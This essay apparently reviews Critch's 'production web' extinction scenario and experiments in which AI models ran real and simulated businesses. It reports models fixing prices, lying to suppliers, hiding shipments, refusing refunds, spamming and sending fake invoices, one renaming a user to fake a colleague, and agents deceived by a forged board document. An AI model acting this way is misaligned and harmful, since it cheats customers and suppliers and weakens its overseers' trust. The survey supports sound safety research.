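Critch had become far more pessimistic. He thought humanity had about a 15% chance of surviving the development of AI. He put a 35% chance on people losing control of one of the first AI systems with general human abilities and dying as a result, and another 50% on **industrial dehumanization**, in which people survive that stage but gradually automate enough industries to sustain an economy without humans. He thought this would most likely happen in the 2030s, with the last people dying in the 2040s from pollution, lack of resources, war or a combination of these. The 35% and 50% figures are much higher than his 2021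 estimates, although the categories aren't quite the same.

Industrial dehumanization is the production web with a different motive. In 2021, Critch mostly blamed competition among people who would have preferred to slow down. In 2024, he also blamed **successionism**, the view that AI should replace humanity, or that it would be acceptable if it did. From conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he estimated that more than 1% of AI developers held this view, and perhaps as many as 10%. He expected a similar share of humanity to tolerate the process and gain power from it until they died too.

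This helps answer Christiano's question about why aligned companies would let their owners die. An owner who doesn't mind human extinction could have a perfectly obedient AI that does nothing to prevent it. But at least 90% of people would still have an excellent reason to object. One reader made this point, noting that people who oppose extinction hold most of the world's money and political power. The reader thought these people would mainly struggle to agree that they were in danger and on what to do about it, and that AI might help with both.

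Critch's remedy was to strengthen industries that serve people and have little use for machines as customers, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment. These industries would have a financial interest in keeping people alive and could lobby for laws to that end. He also thought that products change minds more effectively than arguments, and that ChatGPT had done more to make people take advanced AI seriously than all earlier AI policy reports combined.

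Critch's company uses AI to collect a patient's medical records, research a health question and prepare the patient for a doctor's appointment. He said he would find this work worthwhile even if humanity didn't survive.

Several readers doubted that it would help humanity survive. One asked how people could keep laws in their favor once they had no economic, political or military power. Critch answered that they couldn't, and that they would have to keep some power to avoid extinction. He thought people still had some power in healthcare, because they are its final customers.

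Other readers thought machine industries could outgrow it. If healthcare started as a tenth of the economy and grew by 5% a year while everything else doubled every year, then after ten years healthcare would be more than 60% larger but would make up only about 0.02% of the economy. Patients might be better off than ever, but hospitals could still have too little economic power to secure water that the mining industry also wanted.

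One reader suggested reserving certain jobs for people with professional licenses that machines couldn't hold. This would slow growth, but it would keep people involved in industries like mining and power, where healthcare companies have little influence.

Healthcare AI would also score poorly by the standard Critch used in 2020. He gave preference learning 1 out of 10 largely because companies had strong reasons to fund it, as they do with better healthcare. A reader asked whether commercial interest in healthcare meant the area wasn't neglected. Critch could reply that he wants a profitable industry because it can afford to lobby for people. But hospitals and health companies already lobby, mostly about what they are paid, and a company can treat patients profitably for decades without objecting to automation in other industries, such as mining.

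## What have experiments with AI-run businesses shown?

Critch turned to healthcare because he expected industries run by machines to outgrow those that serve people. Since 2025, several companies and universities have tested a small part of that forecast by letting AI models run real and simulated shops, websites and vending machines.

None of them set out to test the production web. A full test would have to answer four questions:

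1. Can an AI run a company at a profit?
2. Do AI-run companies prefer to trade with each other?
3. Does competition make companies drop human review?
4. Do people end up worse off?

All four are easy to measure badly. A profit figure is of little use unless it includes the cost of running the AI and paying anyone who helps it. To test whether AI companies prefer each other, experimenters would have to offer them the same goods at the same price from a person and from a machine. To test whether companies would switch off review, they would need companies that can do so and would gain from it. Harm may also fall on people outside the business, and the company's accounts won't show it.

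### Can an AI run a company at a profit?

In the best-known trial, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius spent about a month running a shop for the company's San Francisco staff from a small office refrigerator. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace chat program. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, restocked the fridge and also acted as the wholesaler without disclosing this to Claudius.

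The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind, though a six-pack costs $15 online. Claudius also bought a lot of tungsten cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. When an employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

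Anthropic reported in December 2025 that a second phase went much better. Newer models (Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5) ran the shop with better tools, including stock records that showed what each item had cost. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare. But people still delivered the goods, filled the shelves and resolved Claudius's problems with customers. Sales were also small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) put the total from its seven real machines at just over $14,000, before costs.

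Simulations allow longer trials. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) gave models a simulated vending machine to manage and found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs. Every model also had runs that failed. The model would misread a delivery schedule or forget an order, and then seldom recover. These failures didn't coincide with the model's working memory filling up, so a larger memory probably wouldn't have prevented them.

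That result is now out of date. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It pays $2 a day for its location and has to find suppliers, some of which go out of business or try to cheat it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515. The final balance for Grok models rose from $35 with Grok 4.3 to $10,537 with Grok 4.7.

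Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page. Astra made about a quarter of that. The best score has been rising by roughly $822 a month. At that rate, a model would match the human strategy in a little under five years, though progress may not be linear.

A model may also score low because it suspects it is being tested. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains why Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in November. The model suspected throughout the year that it was taking a test, and it remembered details from the original Vending-Bench paper. When a supplier closed, it suspected a trap. It placed only small orders, so it missed out on wholesale prices. Its score may reflect how it behaves in a test more than how it would run a shop.

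Running a company also involves ordinary office work. In *TheAgentCompany* (2024), Xu, Song and colleagues built a simulated software company and gave AI agents 175 tasks, such as writing code and arranging meetings. The best agent in their first results finished 24% of them. Models have improved so much since then that this figure is a poor guide to what agents can do in 2026. In one failure still worth noting, an agent couldn't find the colleague it was supposed to consult in the company's chat system, so it renamed another user to match.

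Real customers have been harder to win than simulated ones. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each founded five real companies, with $1,000 per company. Under the rules described in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), the companies each had a bank account, a debit card, email and a web browser, but no human help. They also couldn't contact strangers to sell to them, and had to offer something customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot. The companies opened on November 30, 2026, and 77 hours later all 15 had lost money.

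| Model | Sales | Average loss per company | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 | $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 | $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 | $311 |

The sales brought in about $700, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026). Astra won because it made little effort, though a company that did nothing would have beaten all 15. Astra had calculated that doing nothing would be the most profitable plan, which Andon Labs attributed more to pessimism than to data.

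Profit after 77 hours is a harsh way to judge a new company, since human founders also pay for a website and advertising before they sell anything. Claude's 11 sales to real customers seem more promising than Astra's first place. A group of human founders working under the same rules would make the losses much easier to interpret.

Two trials by Bottleneck Labs, a company that studies AI agents, went worse. In *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the model had 24 hours, $350 and an existing iPhone app to promote. The app went from 61 users to 66 and brought in no new revenue. Bottleneck Labs put the loss at $447, but the company's cash fell by only $99.50, so most of the loss was presumably the cost of running the model.

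In September, Bottleneck Labs published *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). Seven models each received $300 and had 72 hours to make as much money as possible, but none of them made any. Nearly all of them chose to sleep for most of that time, one for more than 40 hours without a break. Bottleneck Labs paid about $2,800 to run the models, almost eight times the $360 spent on everything else. In Vending-Bench 2, by contrast, running Astra for a simulated year costs $810 and running GPT-6 Sol costs $104, and each model's simulated income easily covers its cost.

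Andon Labs has also opened physical businesses. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) traced how the office fridge led to AI-run stores and cafés within a year. Andon Market opened in San Francisco in April 2026 under an AI manager called Luna, which supervises human staff. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarized a local reporter's visit in September, when the store had no customers and was losing money fast. A Stockholm café managed by an AI called Mona started better. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) looked at its first two weeks, when some customers had probably come to see the AI.

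The San Francisco store may not need to make money. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, saw no clear purpose for it except as marketing for Andon Labs. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that the company makes its money mainly by testing new models for the leading AI developers. Publicity could therefore be worth more to it than grocery sales. This makes the store a poor test of competition, because a normal shop with no customers would close and its rivals would learn from that.

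AI models can make a profit in a simulation and, with a lot of human help, in an office full of friendly customers. None of the AI-run companies that had to find real customers without help has made a profit.

### Do AI companies prefer to trade with each other?

No published trial appears to have given an AI-run company a fair choice between a human supplier and an automated one. The closest evidence comes from markets where AI agents act as buyers.

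Microsoft researchers built one of these markets in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025). In a typical experiment, 100 AI agents shopped for customers who wanted a meal or a home repair, and 300 others represented businesses. The agents searched for each other, exchanged messages, made offers and paid with simulated money. The best models came close to the best possible result for customers when the search tool showed them the right businesses, but they did worse when they had more businesses to choose from.

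Every model also tended to accept the first offer. Bansal and colleagues found that answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. All the sellers in the marketplace were machines, but a person who needed an hour to reply would presumably have lost almost every sale. The steel manufacturer in Grey and Segerie's story ends up buying only from machines for the same reason.

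But competition might weaken this habit. A company whose software accepts the first offer will pay too much for worse goods, and a rival that waits ten minutes to compare offers will have lower costs. Speed would still be an advantage where customers need it, but a smaller one than in the experiment.

AI models may also favor AI-written text. In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues asked models to choose between two items, such as products or films, one described by a person and the other by an AI. The models picked the AI-described item more often than human judges did. A human supplier could get around this by having an AI write the sales pitch, so the bias would push companies to automate their sales departments first.

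Vending-Bench has a competitive version, the Arena, where several models run vending machines at the same location and can trade with each other. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a plan by Claude Fable 5 to become a rival's wholesaler. The model wrote that it saw a chance to profit by "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Control over a rival is a reason, unrelated to speed, for one AI-run company to trade with another. The plan also resembles the dependence in Critch's stories, although here the model meant to make another AI dependent.

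None of these experiments comes close to a closed loop. A vending machine sells drinks to people, and people make the drinks. Even if AI managed every vending machine in America, the machines could only supply each other with drinks. A test of the production web would need companies that use each other's products, such as one that sells data and another that uses the data to sell advertising back to the first. The companies in Make Me a Million-Bench could probably have traded this way, since they had bank accounts and could buy things online, but they had to compete separately for profit and had little more than three days.

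### Does competition make companies drop human review?

The companies in Critch's story drop their alignment check-ins because review slows them down. In Project Vend, extra checking seems to have made the shop more profitable. One of the most useful changes in the second phase was making Claudius look up prices and delivery times before answering a customer. Its prices went up and its customers waited longer, but it stopped making promises it couldn't keep. Anthropic described this as rediscovering that "bureaucracy matters".

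The result shows that skipping checks can be expensive, but it doesn't show that checks survive competition, because the customers had no rival AI shop to go to. A company that drops review saves time but misses the problems review would have caught, and Critch's stories mostly describe the time saved.

Anthropic also tried using a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, as the reviewer. As chief executive, Cash could set targets for Claudius and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credit, so customers got much of the money back in another form. Anthropic thought the shop might have become profitable despite Cash's management.

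Cash also made simpler mistakes. In one message it reported revenue of $2,649.20 toward a $15,000 target and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. On some nights the two agents stopped discussing business and exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning.

Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic thought this was why they shared so many weaknesses. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to sign. A human colleague had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Anthropic had warned after the first phase that a strange failure could spread through an economy if many agents built on similar models went wrong for similar reasons.

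Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* found another weakness when Anthropic let them test the shop in their newsroom. They forged a document in which the company's board suspended Cash's authority and told the shop to stop making a profit. Cash and Claudius discussed the document and accepted it, and everything in the machine became free. The shop went bankrupt, according to a later account on Slashdot.

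The forgery exposes a problem with relying on boards to control automated chief executives. Cash tried to obey its board, as an aligned chief executive should, but couldn't tell that the instruction was fake. An alignment check-in needs some way of verifying the participants' identities.

Andon Market gives an example of human review in a real workplace. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reported that Luna, the store's AI manager, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written the store's lateness policy but had forgotten it until someone reminded it. According to Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, Luna gave several warnings before recommending the dismissal, which people then reviewed and carried out. This arrangement sounds sensible, and it cost Andon Labs almost nothing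 because waiting for approval of a dismissal doesn't reduce grocery sales.

In all these trials, the experimenters set the amount of human review. Anthropic never let Claudius pay for anything without a person involved, and Andon Labs banned human help in Make Me a Million-Bench from the start. No company could choose to drop review to move faster than a rival, so the trials leave Critch's central claim about competition untested. The best evidence on that claim is still He and colleagues' study of an ordinary software company.

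### Do people end up worse off?

The most vivid misbehavior has occurred in the Arena. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of a July test, describes how GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 to fix prices. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

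Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. If the three had been sharing the customers equally, each was earning an average of about 22 cents per customer (a third of 65 cents). By cutting its price by one cent a bottle, Sol could earn 64 cents from every customer, almost three times as much, for as long as nobody responded. Opus soon matched the lower price, and Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty. Management always replied that it had received the report and might or might not act on it, but it never acted.

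The betrayal was good for customers. Competition in the Arena generally reduces the machines' earnings. In the September games, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 ended with 12% to 27% less money than each had made alone. A cartel that held together would recover some of that money from customers.

Whether a cartel forms seems to depend strongly on the model. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed one in the Arena in February. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described a successor that formed cartels less often and earned less. The latest comparison is Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

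| Model | Price-fixing in Andon Labs' simulations |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Formed cartels in 4 of 12 internal runs |
| Claude Fable 5 | Formed cartels in 9 of 12 internal runs |
| Claude Opus 5 | Proposed or joined cartels in all 6 Arena games |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Considered price-fixing about 30 times and never took part, in 4 Arena games |

If price-fixing were a robust agent-agnostic process, changing the model shouldn't matter this much. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 faced different opponents, which may explain part of the difference, but Opus 5.5 repeatedly considered price-fixing and rejected it.

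Opus 5.5 also lied to a supplier about prices. While paying one supplier $1.35 for a soda, it told another that it paid $1.00, a price it had asked for but failed to get. The second supplier matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers too, and kept goods it had never paid for. Grok 4.7 wrote in its own notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments, and it refused refunds to most customers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up.

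GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance and, by Andon Labs' account, never lied. After subtracting the cost of running each model for a year, it still finishes ahead of GPT-6 Sol, but only by about $380, which is close to a tie. Among Claude models, however, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5 colluded less than their predecessors and made less money. Someone who copied the top earner in September would therefore have chosen an honest model, unless they looked only at Claude models, in which case they would have chosen one that joined cartels.

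TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) points out that a model's behavior in a simulation doesn't prove it would act the same way in a live business. Bottleneck Labs' trials suggest that some models would. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses from job seekers' posts on a technology forum and sent them so much advertising that one recipient complained in public. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, so it switched to invoices, billing strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs canceled the invoices immediately.

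These harms are familiar. Fraud, spam and price-fixing are already illegal in most places, and the victims know that something has happened to them. A 72-hour trial can't show the slower harm in the production web, where customers stay happy for years. Andon Market has lasted longer, and Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* reports that it was losing money but its employees were satisfied.

Research on simpler pricing software goes back further and includes evidence from real markets. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had learning programs repeatedly set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs learned to charge more than competitors normally would, even though nobody told them to cooperate and they couldn't exchange messages. If one program cut its price, the others did too, and then prices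 gradually returned to their earlier level.

This is a control loop that keeps prices high without anyone planning it. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that language models also quickly arrive at high prices when they compete. Small differences in the instructions, even in phrases that looked harmless, affected how high the prices went.

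Pricing software may already have led to higher prices for German drivers by weakening competition between gas stations. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues studied these stations, though they had to infer from pricing patterns which ones had adopted the software. Where two stations competed with each other, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it. If the software had just been better at setting prices, a station should have gained from using it alone.

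Collusion counts partly against Critch's argument. The companies in his stories go too far because they can't agree to slow down, while these programs find ways to limit competition that benefit all of them. But the programs only had to coordinate on a price, which every seller can see. Companies would find it much harder to see whether a rival's board still reads its reports, so they might fail to keep human review even if they can keep prices high together.

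### Can an AI legally own or run a company?

Every real business in these trials has a human organization behind it. Andon Labs signed the lease for the Stockholm café, although Mona dealt with the permits. When Claudius tried to hire a staff member as a security officer for $10 an hour, someone had to explain that it had no authority to employ anyone and that the wage was below California's legal minimum. A landlord or employee in a dispute with one of these businesses can sue the people responsible for it. Suppliers may deal with an AI only because they can sue those people too, so the trials don't show how suppliers would treat a company with nobody behind it.

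No country lets an AI own a company in its own right, because the law doesn't treat an AI as a person. The rules on who may run a company vary by place. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every director of a corporation to be human. Wyoming has allowed decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) to register as limited liability companies since 2021, and software may manage them, but they still have members.

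The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could go further by setting up a limited liability company whose founding agreement requires it to do whatever a program decides, then leaving it with no human members. Many states dissolve such a company after 90 days without members, and other scholars doubt that courts would accept the arrangement. No AI-run business in these trials has tried it.

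The companies in a production web could have human shareholders and directors, as most of Critch's do, while software made every decision. If Delaware directors approved whatever the software recommended without reading it, shareholders might be able to sue them for neglecting their duties, but the company would still have a lawful board.

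## How far has the idea shaped research on cooperative AI and multi-agent risk?

Critch's stories did not lead anyone to put an AI in charge of a shop. Research on how AI systems affect each other is more closely connected to him, but much of it began before he published the stories, and some later work cites his other papers instead.

### The agenda that came first

A few months before the post, in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed a new field of research to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. Their first draft dates from August 2019, so the post can't have inspired the paper. Critch may have influenced it in conversation, since they thank him in the acknowledgments.

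In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch praises the paper for bringing together people who worry about extinction and people who study systems of many agents, which he considers rare. He notes that Joel Leibo, who co-wrote it, wasn't on DeepMind's safety team, and hopes for more such crossovers.

Dafoe and colleagues list four things agents need to cooperate: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. In one of their examples, a driver waiting for a parking space blocks the cars behind her. She would let them pass if she knew none of them would take the space, but they cannot make a promise she can believe.

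A board that wanted to keep its alignment check-ins would need all four elements of cooperation that Dafoe and colleagues describe: knowing that rival boards wanted to keep theirs, discussing the matter with them, making a believable promise, and having an institution to punish cheats. The first three are mostly abilities of individual agents, whereas Critch was more interested in what happens whichever agents take part. Only institutions are "structure" in his sense. Dafoe and colleagues also warn that agents can use cooperative skills to exclude others, which is roughly what the companies in a production web do to people.

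The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds this research, has the same origin. Dafoe and five colleagues announced it in *Nature* in May 2021, with $15 million from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit. The article appeared only five weeks after Critch's post, too soon for the post to have prompted the creation of a charity that size.

### Critch's own change of vocabulary

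Critch returned to the production web in a 2023 paper with Russell, which drops the term "RAAP" and doesn't cite the 2021 post. Critch and Russell sort large-scale harms from AI by who is accountable for the technology. They borrow the method from fault trees, which engineers use to check that they have considered every way a machine can fail. They ask five yes-or-no questions about the technology's creators, and the answers divide the harms into six types.

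| Type | Who created the technology | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Diffusion of responsibility | No unified group that is mainly accountable | Predictions of who will be arrested help make themselves true |
| 2. Bigger than expected | A group that expected little effect on society | A popular advice chatbot leads whole groups of friends to quit their jobs |
| 3. Worse than expected | A group that expected a large effect and little danger | An email assistant learns that nervous users accept more of its suggestions |
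| 4. Willful indifference | A group that foresaw harm, didn't intend it and went ahead | A company profits from making its users cause problems for each other |
| 5. Criminal weaponization | A group outside government that intends harm | Criminals load a delivery drone with explosives |
| 6. State weaponization | A government that intends harm | Armies use drones for mass killing |

The six types cover every case because each question has only two answers. Critch and Russell admit that this doesn't make the types useful, since sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case.

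The production web belongs to the first type, as does a smaller story about arrests, in which employers use a free algorithm to screen out applicants who seem likely to be arrested. Innocent people who resemble past criminals can't find work, and some of them steal to get by. The police use the same algorithm, which flags unemployed people as suspects, and each arrest raises the algorithm's confidence in its next prediction. This story is arguably a better example of a RAAP than the production web. If one employer stops using the algorithm, the police and the other employers keep the cycle going. A researcher could also check every step in an ordinary city.

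Diffusion of responsibility differs from a robust process. Critch and Russell give the 2010 flash crash as an example of diffusion of responsibility, their type 1, because trading programs from many companies caused it together. But prices soon recovered, so no robust process was holding them down. A robust process can also have an accountable creator. If a single company had made all the management software in the production web and had known the danger, the disaster would belong to type 4, even if every later event were the same. This is plausible because a handful of companies make the models that most AI agents run on.

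Describing the problem as diffuse responsibility rather than as a RAAP shifts the advice from finding the feedback that keeps the process going to making somebody responsible. Critch and Russell suggest that companies might have to report how they use computing power, as they already report their use of money and controlled substances. They also want one or more institutions to monitor the world's algorithms as a whole, judge whether humanity could still shut them down, and watch for self-contained production webs.

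### How reviewers classified the story

Other researchers soon had to classify the production web story. In June 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published a survey of 135 AI safety and governance researchers, 75 of whom had responded. They had asked which kinds of existential catastrophe from AI were most likely. The choices were a takeover by a superintelligent system, the two kinds of failure in Christiano's *What failure looks like*, war, deliberate misuse, and anything else.

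The survey links to Critch's post, but respondents answered in August 2020, before the post appeared, so they could not have chosen the production web. They disagreed widely, and most were unsure of their own estimates. This suggests that the field was open to new scenarios when Critch published his, but the survey doesn't measure what experts thought of the production web scenario.

In November 2022, a team at DeepMind reviewed the main accounts of AI catastrophe and linked to Critch's post. One member, Ramana Kumar, had commented on Critch's draft. The team sorted each account by its technical cause and by the path from that cause to disaster. They classified the production web's path as the interaction of many systems, as Critch would have wanted, and its cause as specification gaming, in which a system scores well on the goal people gave it without doing what they meant.

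Critch might have liked that half of the label less, because it places the original fault inside the AI systems, as Christiano had argued. The reviewers worried mainly about the other path in their scheme, in which misaligned systems seek power.

Grey and Segerie retell the production web story in their textbook and credit both the 2021 post and the 2023 paper. Their retelling leaves open whether the story ends in sudden disaster or slow decline, and it does not use the term "RAAP". They treat risks of this kind as systemic, meaning that the harm comes from AI's effects on society as a whole and responsibility for it is spread among many actors. Their other long scenario, *AI 2027*, is closer to unipolar than the multipolar production web, because one American company's systems race ahead of everyone else's.

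### Which multi-agent risks does the production web illustrate?

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the Cooperative AI Foundation's first technical report, is the most thorough account of the subject. It cites ARCHES and the 2023 paper, and calls the stories in them "illuminating vignettes", but it doesn't cite the 2021 post. At least one co-author, Jan Kulveit, knew of the post, because he had linked to it in *The self-unalignment problem* (2023). He later led *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), whose argument has a similar structure to the post's.

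The report also cites ARCHES for the claim that aligning each AI with its own principal won't prevent conflict if the principals' interests differ. This claim is close to the center of Critch's argument, but the report also cites Dafoe and colleagues and several others for it. It identifies a report David Manheim published in 2019, two years before the post, as the one most similar to it.

Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a group of AI systems can fail:

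- **Miscoordination** happens when agents want the same thing and still get in each other's way. In one experiment, the researchers trained one model on American rules for letting an ambulance pass and another on Indian rules, which send drivers to the opposite side. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.
- **Conflict** happens when agents with partly different goals end up with a result that they could have improved on without making any of them worse off. Nobody has to fight.
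- **Collusion** happens when agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete, such as by fixing prices.

The production web is mainly a conflict in this sense, because the companies' owners would all prefer an agreement to slow down. Collusion appears in the fast version, when three DAOs agree to divide the Earth among themselves. There is little miscoordination, since no company is trying to help another and failing.

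Hammond and colleagues also describe seven risk factors. The last column of the table applies them to Critch's stories.

| Risk factor | Meaning | In the production web |
|---|---|---|
| Network effects | Small changes in who deals with whom can change how a whole network behaves | Automated companies stop dealing with slower ones |
| Selection pressures | Training and users' choices favor harmful traits | Companies that drop review grow, and others copy them |
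| Destabilizing dynamics | Systems that adapt to each other create feedback loops | Each company's automation puts more pressure on the rest |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises | No board can rely on its rivals to keep their check-ins |
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others don't | Boards and auditors can't tell what the companies are doing |
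| Emergent agency | A group has goals or abilities that none of its members has | Unclear, since Critch advises against treating the web as an agent |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents create new ways to attack and be attacked | Very little |

The closest match is what Hammond and colleagues call network rewiring. They expect AI systems to deal more with each other than with people because other AI systems are available, fast, compatible and cheap. Critch and Russell had already described companies' preference for fully automated trading partners as a step toward the production web. The resemblance is strong, but Hammond and colleagues cite experiments on AI models' preferences when they make this point, so they may have taken the idea from those experiments or from Critch and Russell.

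One of their experiments also bears on Scott Alexander's suggestion that a chain of companies could drift away from serving people. They had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 articles in different styles, then tested how well it could answer factual questions from each version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of roughly 6% of the remaining correct answers each time. Newer models would probably lose less. Companies also get complaints from customers, while nobody corrected the rewritten articles.

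Hammond and colleagues distinguish competitive pressure from selection, which Critch's post does not do. Competitive pressure can exist where nothing adapts, but selection requires some traits to spread and others to disappear. A company might compete fiercely for a ten-year contract, for example, but nobody will copy the winner's methods if the next contract is a decade away. Critch's control loop needs both competition and selection.

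In an experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, later generations of AI agents inherited the strategies of the most successful earlier ones. Claude agents went on cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. GPT-4 agents started at about 70% and declined, and Gemini agents were often below 60%. So selection under the same rules led to different results for different models, which counts against agent-agnosticism. But each population contained only one model, so cooperative models never competed with selfish ones, unlike in the simulations by Willis and colleagues.

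### Rules for an economy of agents

Google DeepMind researchers have since studied economies of AI agents. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues ask whether such an economy arises by accident or by design, and how easily its effects pass into the human economy. They expect an accidental one with few barriers between it and the human economy, and would prefer a deliberate one with more. They propose, among other measures, giving every person's agent the same amount of currency to bid with, so that rich users can't outbid everyone else for shared resources.

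The production web arises by accident, but it fits their second distinction badly because its companies stop needing people's work and money yet keep taking land and water that people need. A barrier that only kept financial crashes out of the human economy would not stop this, so someone would also have to limit what the agents could buy.

Tomašev and four colleagues published *Distributional AGI Safety* three months later. They consider a "patchwork AGI", in which many limited agents with different skills together do what none could do alone. Their safeguards include circuit breakers, reputations and verified identities for agents. The danger they describe comes from agents working well together, while in Critch's stories it comes mostly from owners who can't agree.

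Leibo co-wrote *Virtual Agent Economies*, the 2020 agenda and the 2025 report on multi-agent risk. The idea therefore seems to have reached later work mainly through the cooperative AI researchers, whose work Critch had pointed to as a good example.

Governments have started to take an interest too. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) group AI agents by how much governance they share. A steel company that runs all its own purchasing agents can correct any of them. If it sends them to a marketplace with agreed rules, it can correct only its own and depends on the marketplace to correct the others. On the open internet, there may be nobody in charge. Reid and colleagues make a practical start on the problem of diffuse responsibility by naming who could act on each risk and describing the gap where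 nobody can.

But they don't examine cases in which people break rules they have agreed to, which is one way competition could undo an agreement. The framework wouldn't cover a board that promised to keep its check-ins and then dropped them to save time, even if its software worked perfectly.

Multi-agent risk has a smaller place in the second *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries. They divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The chapters on systemic risks are about jobs and human autonomy, and no chapter is about interactions between AI systems. Reid and colleagues point out that this edition has much more on AI agents than the first, and that Bengio, Clare and colleagues recognize further risks when agents interact.

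### Required reading, or a distraction?

The post had most of its influence on the forums where Critch published it. The reviewer who assigned it to everyone they mentored thought its main insight was already in the work of Eric Drexler, who argued in 2019 that advanced AI might arrive as many separate services. The reviewer found Drexler's version unreadable and thought nobody had paid attention to it. By this account, Critch's contribution was to explain the idea well and connect it to sociology.

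Other training materials also link to the post, including a 2024 curriculum from MATS, a program for new alignment researchers, and a 2022 guide for newcomers to the field. Forum writers were still linking to it in 2026. These links are weak evidence of influence, though, because people can find a post worth mentioning even if it didn't change their work.

The reader who called the post a distraction from problems of agency thought it was well written and didn't deny that structural problems exist. The objection applies more to choosing what to research than to choosing what to read, because a student can read the post in an hour, but a researcher who spends five years on markets can't spend them on deceptive AI. Hammond and colleagues avoid the dispute by excluding risks that could arise in much the same way with a single AI system, though they say those risks are no less important.

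### The technical work that didn't follow

Critch hoped that researchers would write out the fast stories in full technical detail, because software makes most of the decisions in them. They could then slow some steps down to human speed and see what changed. He thought this might be the easiest way for some researchers to learn how to prevent the slow stories.

No published work appears to have done this for the production web. Researchers have simulated parts of it, such as the spread of selfish strategies, but have not described what they found as a RAAP. His question about how much competitive pressure an industry can tolerate also remains open.

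Critch continued his own technical work on cooperation. In 2022, he, Michael Dennis and Russell published a paper, which Hammond and colleagues cite, on programs that can read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. One program defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and another cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two copies of the first cooperate with each other, while two copies of the second defect, even though the second sounds friendlier.

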